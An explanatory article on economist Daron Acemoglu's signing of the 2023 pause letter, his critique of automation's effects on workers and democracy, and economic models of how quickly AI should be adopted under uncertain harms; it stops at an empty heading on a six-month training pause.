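# Daron Acemoglu and the 2023 Letter Calling for a Pause in AI Training

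## The pause letter and Acemoglu's signature

Daron Acemoglu is a Turkish economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how political institutions and new technologies affect who prospers. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson. In spring 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 to prevent powerful technologies from causing large-scale catastrophes, published the letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4.

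### What the institute asked for

The main request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all laboratories immediately pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The request covered only training, the costly computation that produces a new model. It did not cover deployment, or adoption, which is the later use of the finished model in products, firms and public services. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium.

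Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard used in criminal trials, and the institute did not explain how anyone would test a model against it. It cited the OECD's AI principles as legal precedent, but under those principles systems must only pose no unreasonable safety risk, which is a much lower standard. Developers would also work with policymakers on regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell real material from synthetic, auditing, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

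Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It said the pause would not affect "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market" and would concern only the very few companies able to train at this scale. Because nobody can measure how powerful a model is before it exists, the institute proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy. A pause could then cover every run above some threshold, though the institute did not specify one. It admitted that the governance work would take longer than six months, and hoped the pause would build the political will for it.

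So ChatGPT would have stayed on sale, and firms could have kept adopting GPT-4 as fast as they liked. The institute welcomed this, promising an "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of existing systems while society adapted. This fit oddly with Acemoglu's views, since in 2023 he was largely criticizing how companies were already using AI.

### Four questions

The institute made much of its case through four questions. In two of them, it asked whether we should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". Acemoglu shared both concerns and spent much of that year warning about AI's effects on workers and on democracy.

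The other two questions are whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outsmart and replace us, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilization. They come from a different tradition, one concerned with existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The argument usually involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. If such systems arrive before anyone can understand or reliably control them, people may not get a chance to correct the mistake. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute said it was assuming that AGI is possible and closer than many had expected, though it allowed that it might be wrong.

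The letter's references lean heavily towards this second tradition. The institute cited twelve works to support its claim that AI poses profound risks, and about nine of them deal with existential risk or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. These include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* One paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, examines the labor market. None of the twelve is by Acemoglu, who had been modelling automation for about fifteen years.

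Still, items further down the page could appeal to an economist with his interests. The last item on the institute's policy list was well-resourced institutions to cope with "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy)". In the FAQ, the institute counted harm to labor and the concentration of economic power among the present-day problems it took seriously. The economic and existential questions are also not entirely separate. Goldfarb (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, offered an economic interpretation of all four questions in the talk *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?*

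Other people who cared most about present harms would not accept the rest of the letter. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whose work the institute had cited, was among those who objected that it amplified a science-fiction scenario at the expense of problems AI was already causing. Acemoglu signed even though he had a similarly low opinion of extinction talk.

### The signature and his reasons for it

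There was some reason to check Acemoglu's signature, because the letter leaked onto social media before its launch and some people maliciously added names that did not belong there. The Future of Life Institute said in its FAQ that it had since improved its process and that every name at the top of the list was genuine. A PDF the institute made on 5 May 2023, when it counted 27,565 signatures, lists Acemoglu, with his MIT post and prizes, among "the most prominent signatories", about fifty places below the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

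The institute's staff wrote the letter, consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. Acemoglu had no visible role in writing it.

Acemoglu himself confirmed that he had signed the letter. On 2 June 2023 the podcast VoxTalks Economics released *Power and progress* (2023), an interview about his and Simon Johnson's new book of the same name. The episode notes list "why he signed that letter" among the topics. Translated transcripts from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, the network of economists behind the podcast, give his answer at some length.

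In the Italian transcript from CEPR (2023), the interviewer, Tim Phillips, asks about taxing AI to slow its adoption. Acemoglu first warns against his own side of the argument. The political record of blocking new technology is terrible, and *Why Nations Fail*, his earlier book with Robinson, is full of interest groups that did so with disastrous results. He then asks how much humanity would lose if the adoption and development of large language models were delayed by six months. He does not think anyone could argue that the loss would be enormous, and he says this is why he became one of the early signatories. He thought AI was moving too fast and down a wrong path, and that society had neither the regulation nor the understanding to respond. He signed, reluctantly, because he thought people needed a wake-up call.

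Phillips objected that people in technology companies found a six-month pause wildly impractical. Acemoglu replied that he had known the laboratories would not stop. According to CEPR's French version, he said the aim was to build a broad coalition. He added that he did not believe halting AI was the right solution anyway, then discussed changes to the tax code.

One strength of this argument for signing is that it doesn't depend on a belief in AGI or a probability of extinction. It requires only the judgement that a six-month delay would do little harm and that the time, or at least the publicity, might be useful. But the argument doesn't fully fit the letter. Acemoglu was weighing a delay in both adoption and development, while the institute had asked for a delay in training and had expressly left existing products alone. And if AI is on the wrong path, laboratories can resume the same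 path after a six-month pause. Acemoglu's own remedy is to redirect AI by designing it to help workers more and replace them less. He was still asking for this in July 2026, when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) quoted him on "the urgent need to redirect AI".

In *Rethinking AI*, slides from the same month prepared for the White House's council of science advisers, Acemoglu (2023) quoted *The Economist*'s statement that heavy regulation, "or indeed a pause, today seems an over-reaction". He then turned to his causes for concern, so the quotation is no sign that he had changed his mind in the weeks since signing the letter.

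### Why other people signed

Signing without expecting a pause was normal. For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories for their reasons. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. About one in four answered, which gave the students 37 contributions, some through online forms. They spoke personally with 21 people.

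Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the letter's main signatories gave it the potential for public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Others were true believers, including James Koppel, who works on software quality and argued that if powerful AI had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humankind, nobody should pursue it.

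These signatories all felt that development was going too fast, and they wanted to get somebody's attention. Some wanted to reach the developers. A company caught in a race cannot easily slow down alone, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted to reach regulators or the general public. Their worries included misinformation, fraud, weapons, the power of a few large companies, and jobs. Acemoglu's stated reasons for signing were similar.

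Acemoglu probably did not contribute to Struckman and Kupiec's paper, since he is not among the 27 people they thanked by name. But they may well have emailed him as an early signatory at MIT, and some contributors stayed anonymous, so he can't be ruled out entirely.

The students wrote the study for an MIT class in the spring of 2023, and it was not peer reviewed. They acknowledged its "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They were also careless with numbers. They put the total at over 50,000 signatures, but the institute counted 27,565 in early May and a little over 30,000 in September. They wrote that "most interviewees" raised job losses, then in the next sentence that all respondents found the coming changes unnerving, and in a short version for Communications of the ACM that experts were "universally concerned". They acknowledged that one interviewee, the former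 Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed the letter. The interviewees read and approved how the students represented them. The study is decent evidence that people signed for very different reasons, but it doesn't reliably show how many people held each one.

### What became of the pause

No pause took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an earlier version of the letter. He also complained that the letter lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

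When the six months ran out, Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute and the letter's chief promoter, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. Acemoglu, one of the more reluctant signatories, had not expected one either. Tegmark said his main goal was to let people discuss whether to slow down without fear of looking like Luddites.

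By that measure, Tegmark could claim some success. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023) listed hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. These followed the letter, but it may not have caused them, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming politicians anyway. The institute also gathered statements from eight prominent signatories. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was the critical one, noting that no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to openness about its training data. Acemoglu was not among the eight. A year after the letter, the institute's director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the race between companies was still out of control and unregulated. OpenAI released GPT-5 in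 August 2025.

In 2026, employees of the leading laboratories revived the idea of slowing down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reported that 1,224 of them had signed a new letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. In 2023, the institute had argued that a public commitment by all the laboratories would relieve the competitive pressure on each of them to keep training.

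## The 2023 argument about jobs and democracy

Acemoglu was criticizing the direction of AI before the pause letter. In February 2023 he and Simon Johnson, his MIT colleague and a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote *What's Wrong with ChatGPT?*, a column in The Bhutanese. They expected companies to replace customer-service staff with chatbots that would not help customers with problems such as a burst pipe. They thought even investors would lose, because executives were cutting payrolls instead of improving what they sold.

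Five more texts followed that year: the book *Power and Progress* in May, a New York Times article in June, a policy memo in September, Senate testimony in November and an essay for the IMF's magazine in December. Johnson co-wrote all but the testimony, and the MIT labor economist David Autor was a third author of the memo. None of the six includes a call for laboratories to stop training models.

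### How automation can lower wages

Acemoglu and Johnson dispute what they call the productivity bandwagon, the assumption among many economists that wages will rise when output per worker does. *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) gives the simplest version of their objection, which is that firms decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add to output or sales, known as marginal productivity, rather than on average output per worker. A factory that replaces most of its staff with robots has enormous output per remaining worker but may have no reason to hire another.

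A job is a bundle of tasks, and automation moves some of those tasks from people to machines. The people who did them must look for other work, where they compete with the workers already there and push down wages. But automation also saves money. If the product gets cheaper, the firm may sell more of it and need more people for the tasks its machines can't do, or customers may spend their savings on other things, so that other industries hire. A technology may also create new tasks. Henry Ford's assembly lines automated much craft work, but they also required designers, machine operators, inspectors and clerks. Wages rise or fall depending on how these effects add up.

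A piece of bookkeeping helps here:

average pay = labor's share of output × output per worker

Automation raises output per worker and lowers labor's share of income. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson report in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that labor's share in American manufacturing fell from 74 to 46 percent between 1981 and 2016. Output per worker therefore had to rise by about 61 percent to keep average pay from falling. In the economy as a whole, the share fell from 58 to 52 percent, so a rise of about 12 percent was enough, and output per worker rose by much more than that over the 35 years. On these figures, automation slowed the growth of average pay but did not reduce it.

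Acemoglu's stronger evidence is about who lost from automation. In *Written Testimony* (2023), he told a Senate committee that automation accounts for at least half, and perhaps three quarters, of the surge in American wage inequality, and that employment and wages had fallen more in regions that adopted industrial robots faster.

The size of the savings matters too. For example, if a firm pays a worker $20 to do a task, software that does it for $19 saves 5 percent and removes the whole $20 wage. The firm has only $1 left to cut prices or buy anything else, so almost no work appears elsewhere. Software that does the task for $5 saves 75 percent and frees $15 for other spending. If 60 cents of each dollar saved ends up as somebody's wages, the $19 software brings back 60 cents in wages and the $5 software brings back $9, not counting the wages of the people who build the software.

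Acemoglu and Johnson call the $19 kind so-so automation. Their usual example is the self-checkout kiosk, which has customers do the cashier's scanning and barely changes grocery prices. In the illustration, savings alone make up for less than half of the lost wage even with the excellent software, which is why they emphasize new tasks so much. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. They think such work emerged more slowly after about 1970 for people without a college degree, while automation continued as before.

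New tasks may not be enough, because workers also need the power to claim a share of the gains. In a June 2023 talk on the book (summarized in Markus Academy, 2025), Acemoglu gave the example of the American car industry, which had both new tasks and strong unions until the 1980s and then lost both.

### Spinners and weavers

The book's example of the bandwagon failing is the British cotton industry, where machines automated two stages of production with opposite results. Acemoglu and Johnson reexamined the evidence in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labor. By about 1795, powered machines had cut this to 300 hours. Yarn became so cheap that demand for weavers rose sharply. People still wove by hand, at home, and many former spinners took up the trade, so the bandwagon worked for about twenty years.

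Then the factories adopted power looms. Several hundred thousand skilled weavers lost their livelihoods to a smaller number of factory workers on lower pay, and the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. New tasks were scarce until at least the 1830s, when the railways came. The weavers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. In 1819 the economist David Ricardo assured Parliament that machines did not reduce the need for workers, but two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying he had changed his mind.

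The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts that this history proves much. In *Book review*, published on his site Noahpinion in 2024, he quoted the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who estimates that between 1770 and 1820 British real wages rose about 12 percent and output per worker about 16 percent. If those estimates are right, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Smith also pointed out that Chinese garment workers used descendants of the same machines while their wages rose rapidly.

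Acemoglu and Johnson accept that historians disagree about wages across the whole economy, and say only that the collapse in weaving is beyond dispute. The weavers' experience shows that a productive machine can ruin a large group of people, and that the recovery may come too late for them. What Acemoglu told the Senate was closer to a broader claim, that automation held down pay across Britain for a century, which the weavers' experience doesn't show.

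### Information, advertising and surveillance

Acemoglu's worry about democracy starts with who controls information. In the New York Times article *Big Tech is bad. Big AI will be worse*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) traced this control from the scribes of Mesopotamia to the owners of newspapers and radio stations, and predicted that AI would give it to Microsoft and Google. They expected people to ask a chatbot a question and get one supposedly definitive answer, with no easy way to check the sources. Chatbots now often link to their sources, so that detail is out of date. By November, Acemoglu was less sure that the two companies would gain this control, and he told the Senate that open-source models and small providers might make the market fairly competitive.

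Most large platforms depend on advertising revenue. They earn more when people stay longer and react more, so they have built algorithms that favor provocative and emotional material. Acemoglu expected AI to make this worse by finding each user's weak spots. In 2023 this argument fit social media companies better than a firm like OpenAI, which was selling subscriptions to ChatGPT. Acemoglu named subscriptions as one of the healthier alternatives to advertising.

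At work, the same technology lets employers watch people more closely. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a call-center company in Colombia whose software checks video from employees' homes and sends managers screenshots of anyone eating at their desk or looking at a phone. An employer who can enforce effort this way has less need to win workers' goodwill with higher pay. Workers lose bargaining power as well as privacy, and Acemoglu and Johnson count organized workers among the few forces that have ever made powerful companies share their gains. The workers being monitored have almost no say in the design of these systems.

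In his testimony, Acemoglu cited research that found that American districts where Chinese imports or robots had destroyed jobs became more polarized and more willing to support extremists. If AI widens inequality, he expects more polarization and support for extremists, which would weaken democracy and make it less able to respond to AI.

Each link is plausible, but nearly all of the evidence comes from social media, trade and older machines. Acemoglu admitted to the senators that the evidence on generative AI was "not conclusive". Smith's more basic complaint is that the book treats persuasion in an open society as a form of power alongside slavery and feudalism. This is a fair criticism of the book's account of how technologists won the argument over policy. It has less force against the advertising argument, where the complaint is about manipulation and who owns the channel.

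### What they asked governments to do

In February, Acemoglu and Johnson proposed no policies. They appealed to executives' self-interest, citing Henry Ford as an employer who understood that workers are also customers. By May, they had proposed more than a dozen steps in their book, according to Loungani, who reviewed it for the IMF. These ranged from breaking up big technology companies to reforming academia, and Loungani thought that organizing workers mattered most. The book also proposes a tax on digital advertising and subsidies for technologies that raise labor's share of income.

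In their June article, Acemoglu and Johnson made three proposals. They wanted people to own the data that companies use to build AI, and they wanted regulation to protect privacy and push back against surveillance. They also wanted the corporate tax rate to rise with a company's profits in dollars, so that shareholders of the largest companies would want to split them up. The article came out a week after the podcast in which Acemoglu explained why he had signed the pause letter. He and Johnson did not mention the letter in the article, but they warned that "arms races without restrictions generally do not end well".

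By September the proposals looked more like a program for a government. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023), in *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, wanted five things from Washington:

- equal tax rates on employing workers and on owning equipment or algorithms
- workplace safety rules that limit surveillance, ideally with more say for workers in how AI develops
- more money for research on AI that complements people
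- a center of AI expertise inside the government
- advice from that center on which tools public schools and health programs should adopt

They added that the government should restrict the deployment of untested AI where it could put workers at risk, for example in hiring, firing and monitoring. No proposal in the six texts comes closer to slowing AI down, but it applies to the use of finished models, which the pause letter did not propose to restrict.

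In support of the tax proposal, Acemoglu told the Senate in November that firms and workers together pay taxes of 25 to 30 percent on labor, compared with about 5 percent on equipment and computers. He also asked for property rights in data, a digital advertising tax, limits on surveillance, antitrust action, and research funding, perhaps through a new agency modeled on the National Institutes of Health. The December essay combined most of these proposals with the restriction on untested AI.

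So all six texts ask for redirection. Two of them, the memo and the December essay, add a narrow brake on deployment.

### Can anyone steer it?

In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* (2023), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, admired the book but thought it was wrong about AI. He thought its gloomy forecast rested on two assumptions, that AI would bring only small productivity gains and that the firms adopting it would be short-sighted about their workers, and he rejected both. Programmers with AI assistants were already up to 50 percent more productive. Reorganizing a business around AI is also difficult and expensive, so firms will only do it when the gain is large. And demand for radiologists had grown since 2016, as the book itself reports, although AI experts had once said it was time to stop training them.

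His point about expense weakens the $19 software example, since few managers would rebuild a department to save 5 percent. But a firm can save money in a way that leaves society worse off. If the worker paid $20 could earn only $15 elsewhere, because this employer pays unusually well, the $19 software saves the firm $1 and costs the worker $5, leaving the two together $4 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn this kind of premium. Even large productivity gains wouldn't settle the matter, because it would still be unclear who would receive them.

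Smith's deeper objection is that nobody can tell in advance whether an invention will replace workers or assist them. He asks who would choose between technologies, and imagines "mandarins in a room" throwing darts. Acemoglu and Johnson propose to judge a technology by whether it raises or lowers labor's share of income, but that effect can be seen only after people have been using the technology. They admit in the book that automation is hard to distinguish from other uses of digital technology, and that a tax on it is therefore impractical for now. Smith found no example in the book of a government or union getting a company to choose a different technology for the sake of its workers.

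He adds that economists have no better record than engineers. He counters Acemoglu's finding that robots reduce employment with six studies that mostly suggest the opposite. Five cover firms that adopted robots or other advanced technology. Such firms can grow by taking business from rivals that then shrink, so these studies don't establish what happens to total employment. The sixth covers local labor markets and still finds that automation tends to help. In 2026, Smith noted on Noahpinion that employment rates for Americans in their early twenties and for those aged 25 to 54 were about where they had been before ChatGPT. He thought existing AI might already complement workers well enough without any steering.

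The best reply in Acemoglu's own texts accepts part of this argument. The September memo concedes that it is hard to target worker-friendly AI "in the abstract" and proposes starting with education, health care and the skilled trades, where useful tools are easy to imagine. A tool could help an electrician with a rare fault, or a nurse with a diagnosis that used to need a doctor. The 2026 paper explains why government would have leverage in health care and education. Public insurance programs pay 43 percent of America's $4.9 trillion health bill, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools up to age 18. After a 2009 law offered hospitals incentives to adopt electronic records, their use rose from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all in under a decade.

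This is a decent answer to the question of who decides. A school system choosing a teaching tool is a customer that has to choose something anyway, and it doesn't need to approve every invention in the country. Equal taxation requires no forecasts, and on taxes the two sides are closer than they sound. Smith's preferred alternative is a wage subsidy funded by taxing income from capital. Acemoglu suggests, among other ways to even up the tax code, cutting or abolishing payroll taxes, which would similarly make workers cheaper to employ.

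The law on electronic records is a weaker answer to the problem of prediction, because it shows that Washington can get hospitals to buy a technology, but not that it can pick one that is good for their staff. Gans returned to this problem in 2026, complaining that the three economists' definition of pro-worker AI combines two aims that can conflict. They want tools that expand what workers can do and also make expertise more valuable, but expertise pays well partly because it is scarce. A tool that lets more people do skilled work may lower the pay of those who already do it, as mass literacy once did for people who could read. Gans would start by asking what the market is failing to price, and he found it hard to see how the paper's answer to that question connected to its nine policies.

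The three economists concede much of this. One of their examples of a promising tool is an assistant that guides cleaners through their work and checks the results by camera. They compare it with the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss its delivery drivers, and guess that the technology is much the same. The difference, they write, is "intention rather than technology", and they can't say which version employers will prefer. If they are right, funding better research will have a limited effect, because an employer can turn a helpful tool into a controlling one after buying it. Policy would then have to rely more on limits on monitoring and a real say for workers, which govern how people use AI after laboratories have built it.

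## A formal case for slow adoption

In July 2023 Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, a graduate student at MIT, released a mathematical paper that argues more directly for slowing the use of AI than any of that year's essays. The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), examines whether it ever makes sense to hold back a technology that would raise growth, and finds that it can under specified conditions. Acemoglu made the point informally in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024), saying that some people think technology should always move at maximum speed, but "I don't think there's any rule like that in economics".

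### How the model works

In the model, each of the economy's many sectors starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation, mass unemployment or cyberattacks. Some of the sectors using it by then can't switch back. The two economists give the example of secondary education, where schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

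The model has these quantities:

- Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and the new technology. They grow at yearly rates gₒ and gₙ, and gₙ is larger.
- α measures how well the new technology suits a sector, which produces Qₒ with the old technology and αQₙ with the new one.
- δ is the yearly damage, as a multiple of Qₙ, in a sector that uses the new technology after a disaster. Some sectors have a higher δ than others.
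- η is the probability that a sector using the new technology when disaster strikes can't switch back.
- μ is society's current belief that a disaster is coming at all.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming, so the average wait is 1/λ years.
- ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. It has to be higher than gₙ, or the sums become infinite.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. The estimated probability that one is, μ, falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) as long as none occurs, where 1/λ is the average wait if one is coming. If μ starts at 20 percent and the average wait is 20 years, μ drops to 13 percent after ten years without a disaster and to 5 percent after thirty. It falls just as fast whether or not any sector is using the technology.

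A planner who counts everyone's gains and losses should switch a sector to the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μλη is the chance that disaster strikes this year and the sector is stuck with the new technology. The bracket is what society would then lose each year for good, which is the old technology's output plus the damage beyond what the new technology still produces. Dividing by ρ − g converts this growing yearly loss into a present value. This version of the rule assumes that δ is at least as large as α, so that after a disaster everyone who can go back to the old technology should.

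In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial value of μ at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to count lesser harms. The two technologies start at the same quality, and the old one grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. People discount the future at 4 percent, half of the adopting sectors get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

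In a mid-range sector, a disaster would cause damage equal to three times output. If output with the old technology is 100, then after 20 years without a disaster the new technology would add 13 a year, but the expected loss would be 44, so the sector should wait. After 36 such years, the gain would be 24 and the expected loss just under 23, so the sector should switch.

### Slow at first, then faster

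With these numbers, no sector should adopt for about 18 years. Half should have adopted by year 35, and all soon after year 40, starting with the safest. Adoption speeds up because expected damage is proportional to the belief μ, so each time μ halves, society can tolerate roughly twice the damage. This acceleration depends on sectors differing mainly in how dangerous the technology is. In an appendix to the working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) show that if sectors differ in how useful it is instead, learning tends to make adoption quick at first and slower later.

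Their most surprising result is that it may be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption starts sooner than it would for a slower-growing technology, in about year 9, because the new technology quickly pulls ahead of the old one. But damage grows with the technology's quality, so the harm from a disaster also increases faster. And when later benefits are very large, a delay of a few years reduces the total only slightly.

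The 60-year figure depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3.8 percent growth and 4 percent discounting, ρ − gₙ is only 0.002, so permanent damage that starts at 1 a year counts as a loss of 500. Discounting at 5 percent reduces the loss to 83. With that one change in the rule, full adoption takes about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, and the surprising result disappears. The example is therefore less robust than it looks, although adoption in the model still falls towards zero as gₙ approaches ρ.

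The result also requires damages to be large and to grow with the technology. If damage is smaller than output, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The working paper shows that the same is true if damage is a fixed amount. They argue that many feared dangers of AI do grow with its capabilities, such as disinformation, which becomes more harmful when a model writes better.

A small example shows the logic. It is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper. Suppose a technology is harmful with probability 20 percent. If it is safe, it yields 4 now and 6 later. If it is harmful, using it costs 40. Then

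adopting now = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0

waiting until the truth comes out = 0.8 × 6 = 4.8

Waiting gives up the early gain of 4 but avoids the damage of 40. If the later gain and the damage both double, adopting now is worth 0.8 × 16 − 0.2 × 80 = −3.2 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, so waiting is better by 12.8 instead of 4.8. The increase comes entirely from the greater damage. If only the later gain doubles, adopting now is worth 4.8 and waiting is worth 9.6, so the gap stays at 4.8, because those who wait still collect the later gain.

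### Firms and taxes

Firms follow the same rule as the planner, except that they count only the damage they will bear themselves, so they adopt too soon. In one example, a firm in a sector where damage would be four times output counts only damage of twice output. Every sector has then adopted by about year 31 instead of year 43 or, with the faster technology, by year 40 instead of year 59. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform would be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last.

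Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reported that the two economists found taxes ineffective. That is too strong. A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, would correct the problem completely in the model:

tax = μλη(δ − γ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)

Here γ is the part of the damage that the firm bears. However, a government would need to know δ and γ for every sector. A single tax for all sectors requires less knowledge and delays adoption by every firm, but the firms with the least to lose still adopt first. The single tax works fully only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to their own firms.

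Otherwise, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest what they call a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-damage sectors adopt the technology and bans it in the others until a set date. This can be better than no regulation, and combining it with a tax is better still. The sandbox resembles both the restriction on untested AI in hiring and firing that Acemoglu proposed in his September 2023 memo and the European Union's stricter rules for high-risk uses.

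### What if people learn only by using it?

In the main example, the probability that society assigns to a disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent during the first 18 years, when nobody is using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification, though not an unreasonable one, since people can often recognize a misuse before a technology is widespread. They also try a version in which some sectors face almost no damage. Those sectors can adopt the technology almost at once, but society still learns nothing from their use of it.

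Joshua Gans, who had also criticized the forecast in *Power and Progress*, thinks the result depends on this assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. In the illustration above, suppose that waiting reveals nothing. Adopting later would then be worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 40 = −3.2, so nobody would adopt, and waiting is worth 0. Now suppose that a trial in 10 percent of sectors reveals the truth. The trial is worth 0.1 × (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 40) = −0.48, and afterwards every sector can act on the findings, which is worth 4.8. The total is 4.32, close to the 4.8 from learning the truth without a trial. This assumes that a tenth of the sectors suffer only a tenth of the damage, which wouldn't hold for a harm that spreads.

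Gans's own model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of adoption and, if it is harmful, a larger damage d. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm appears in the first period equals the share of the economy using AI. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that AI is harmful. If half the economy adopts it and no harm appears in the first period, their estimate falls to 11 percent, but if nobody adopts it, their estimate stays at 20 percent.

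When adoption is reversible, adopting everywhere at once is worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

where β is the weight on the second period. The last term contains no damage because the planner will have learned the truth and will stop if AI is harmful. With b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9, a planner who could learn nothing would refuse AI above a 25 percent chance of harm. One who learns by doing should accept up to 39 percent.

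When adoption can't be undone, the answer depends on whether the planner is an optimist, who would adopt on present beliefs, or a pessimist, who wouldn't. Gans compares first-period adoption with what the planner would choose if learning were impossible:

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
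| With time alone | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

When adoption is irreversible, someone pessimistic enough still won't try AI at all. For everyone else, learning by doing favors partial adoption, which is fairly close to what Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. The argument for faster adoption is clearest when society can reverse its decision.

It is hard to say in general whether testing a technology before release can reveal its harms. Gans grants that such tests work well for drugs and building codes, but thinks they work badly where people change their behavior in response to the technology. One of his examples is education, where AI may demotivate students at first and later give them new ways to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman used education as their example of a change that may be impossible to reverse. If both points are right, schools have to use AI to find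 out whether it is harmful and may then be unable to remove it. This is a reason to try it in a few schools first.

Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls for this kind of small-scale experiment and for ways to make adoption more reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman list experiments in a few sectors as a subject for future work. The economist Tyler Cowen had already suggested in a 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, that selective early adoption might help people learn. Cowen also raised two concerns that a model with a single planner does not address: rival nations with less reliable safety procedures, and the risk that a central regulator would push development into forms that are harder to monitor.

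### Limited release as a test

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model the size of the experiment as a choice. A developer with a finished AI system can release it to everyone or first to a limited group, which is called beta testing. More testers make the test more likely to be informative, but the first testers raise that chance the most. In one version of their formula, testing with a hundredth of the users needed for certainty gives a one in ten chance of learning something. Some testing is therefore always worthwhile when the release is reversible and the risks are uncertain enough to rule out a full release.

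Developers in this model test their systems voluntarily, but with too many users, because they ignore most of the harm to others and are more optimistic about the risks. Taxes don't solve this. An optimistic developer expects to pay little in damages, and if the government adjusts the tax to each developer's beliefs, developers will pretend to be pessimists. The three economists propose that a regulator cap the number of users while uncertainty is high, then approve or withdraw the system once the results are in. If a release is irreversible, testing is pointless in their model, and the regulator can only allow or forbid the system based on current beliefs.

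Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that firms would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. They now point to Anthropic, which released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. This example shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a product voluntarily, but not whether the group was the right size.

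### A six-month pause in training

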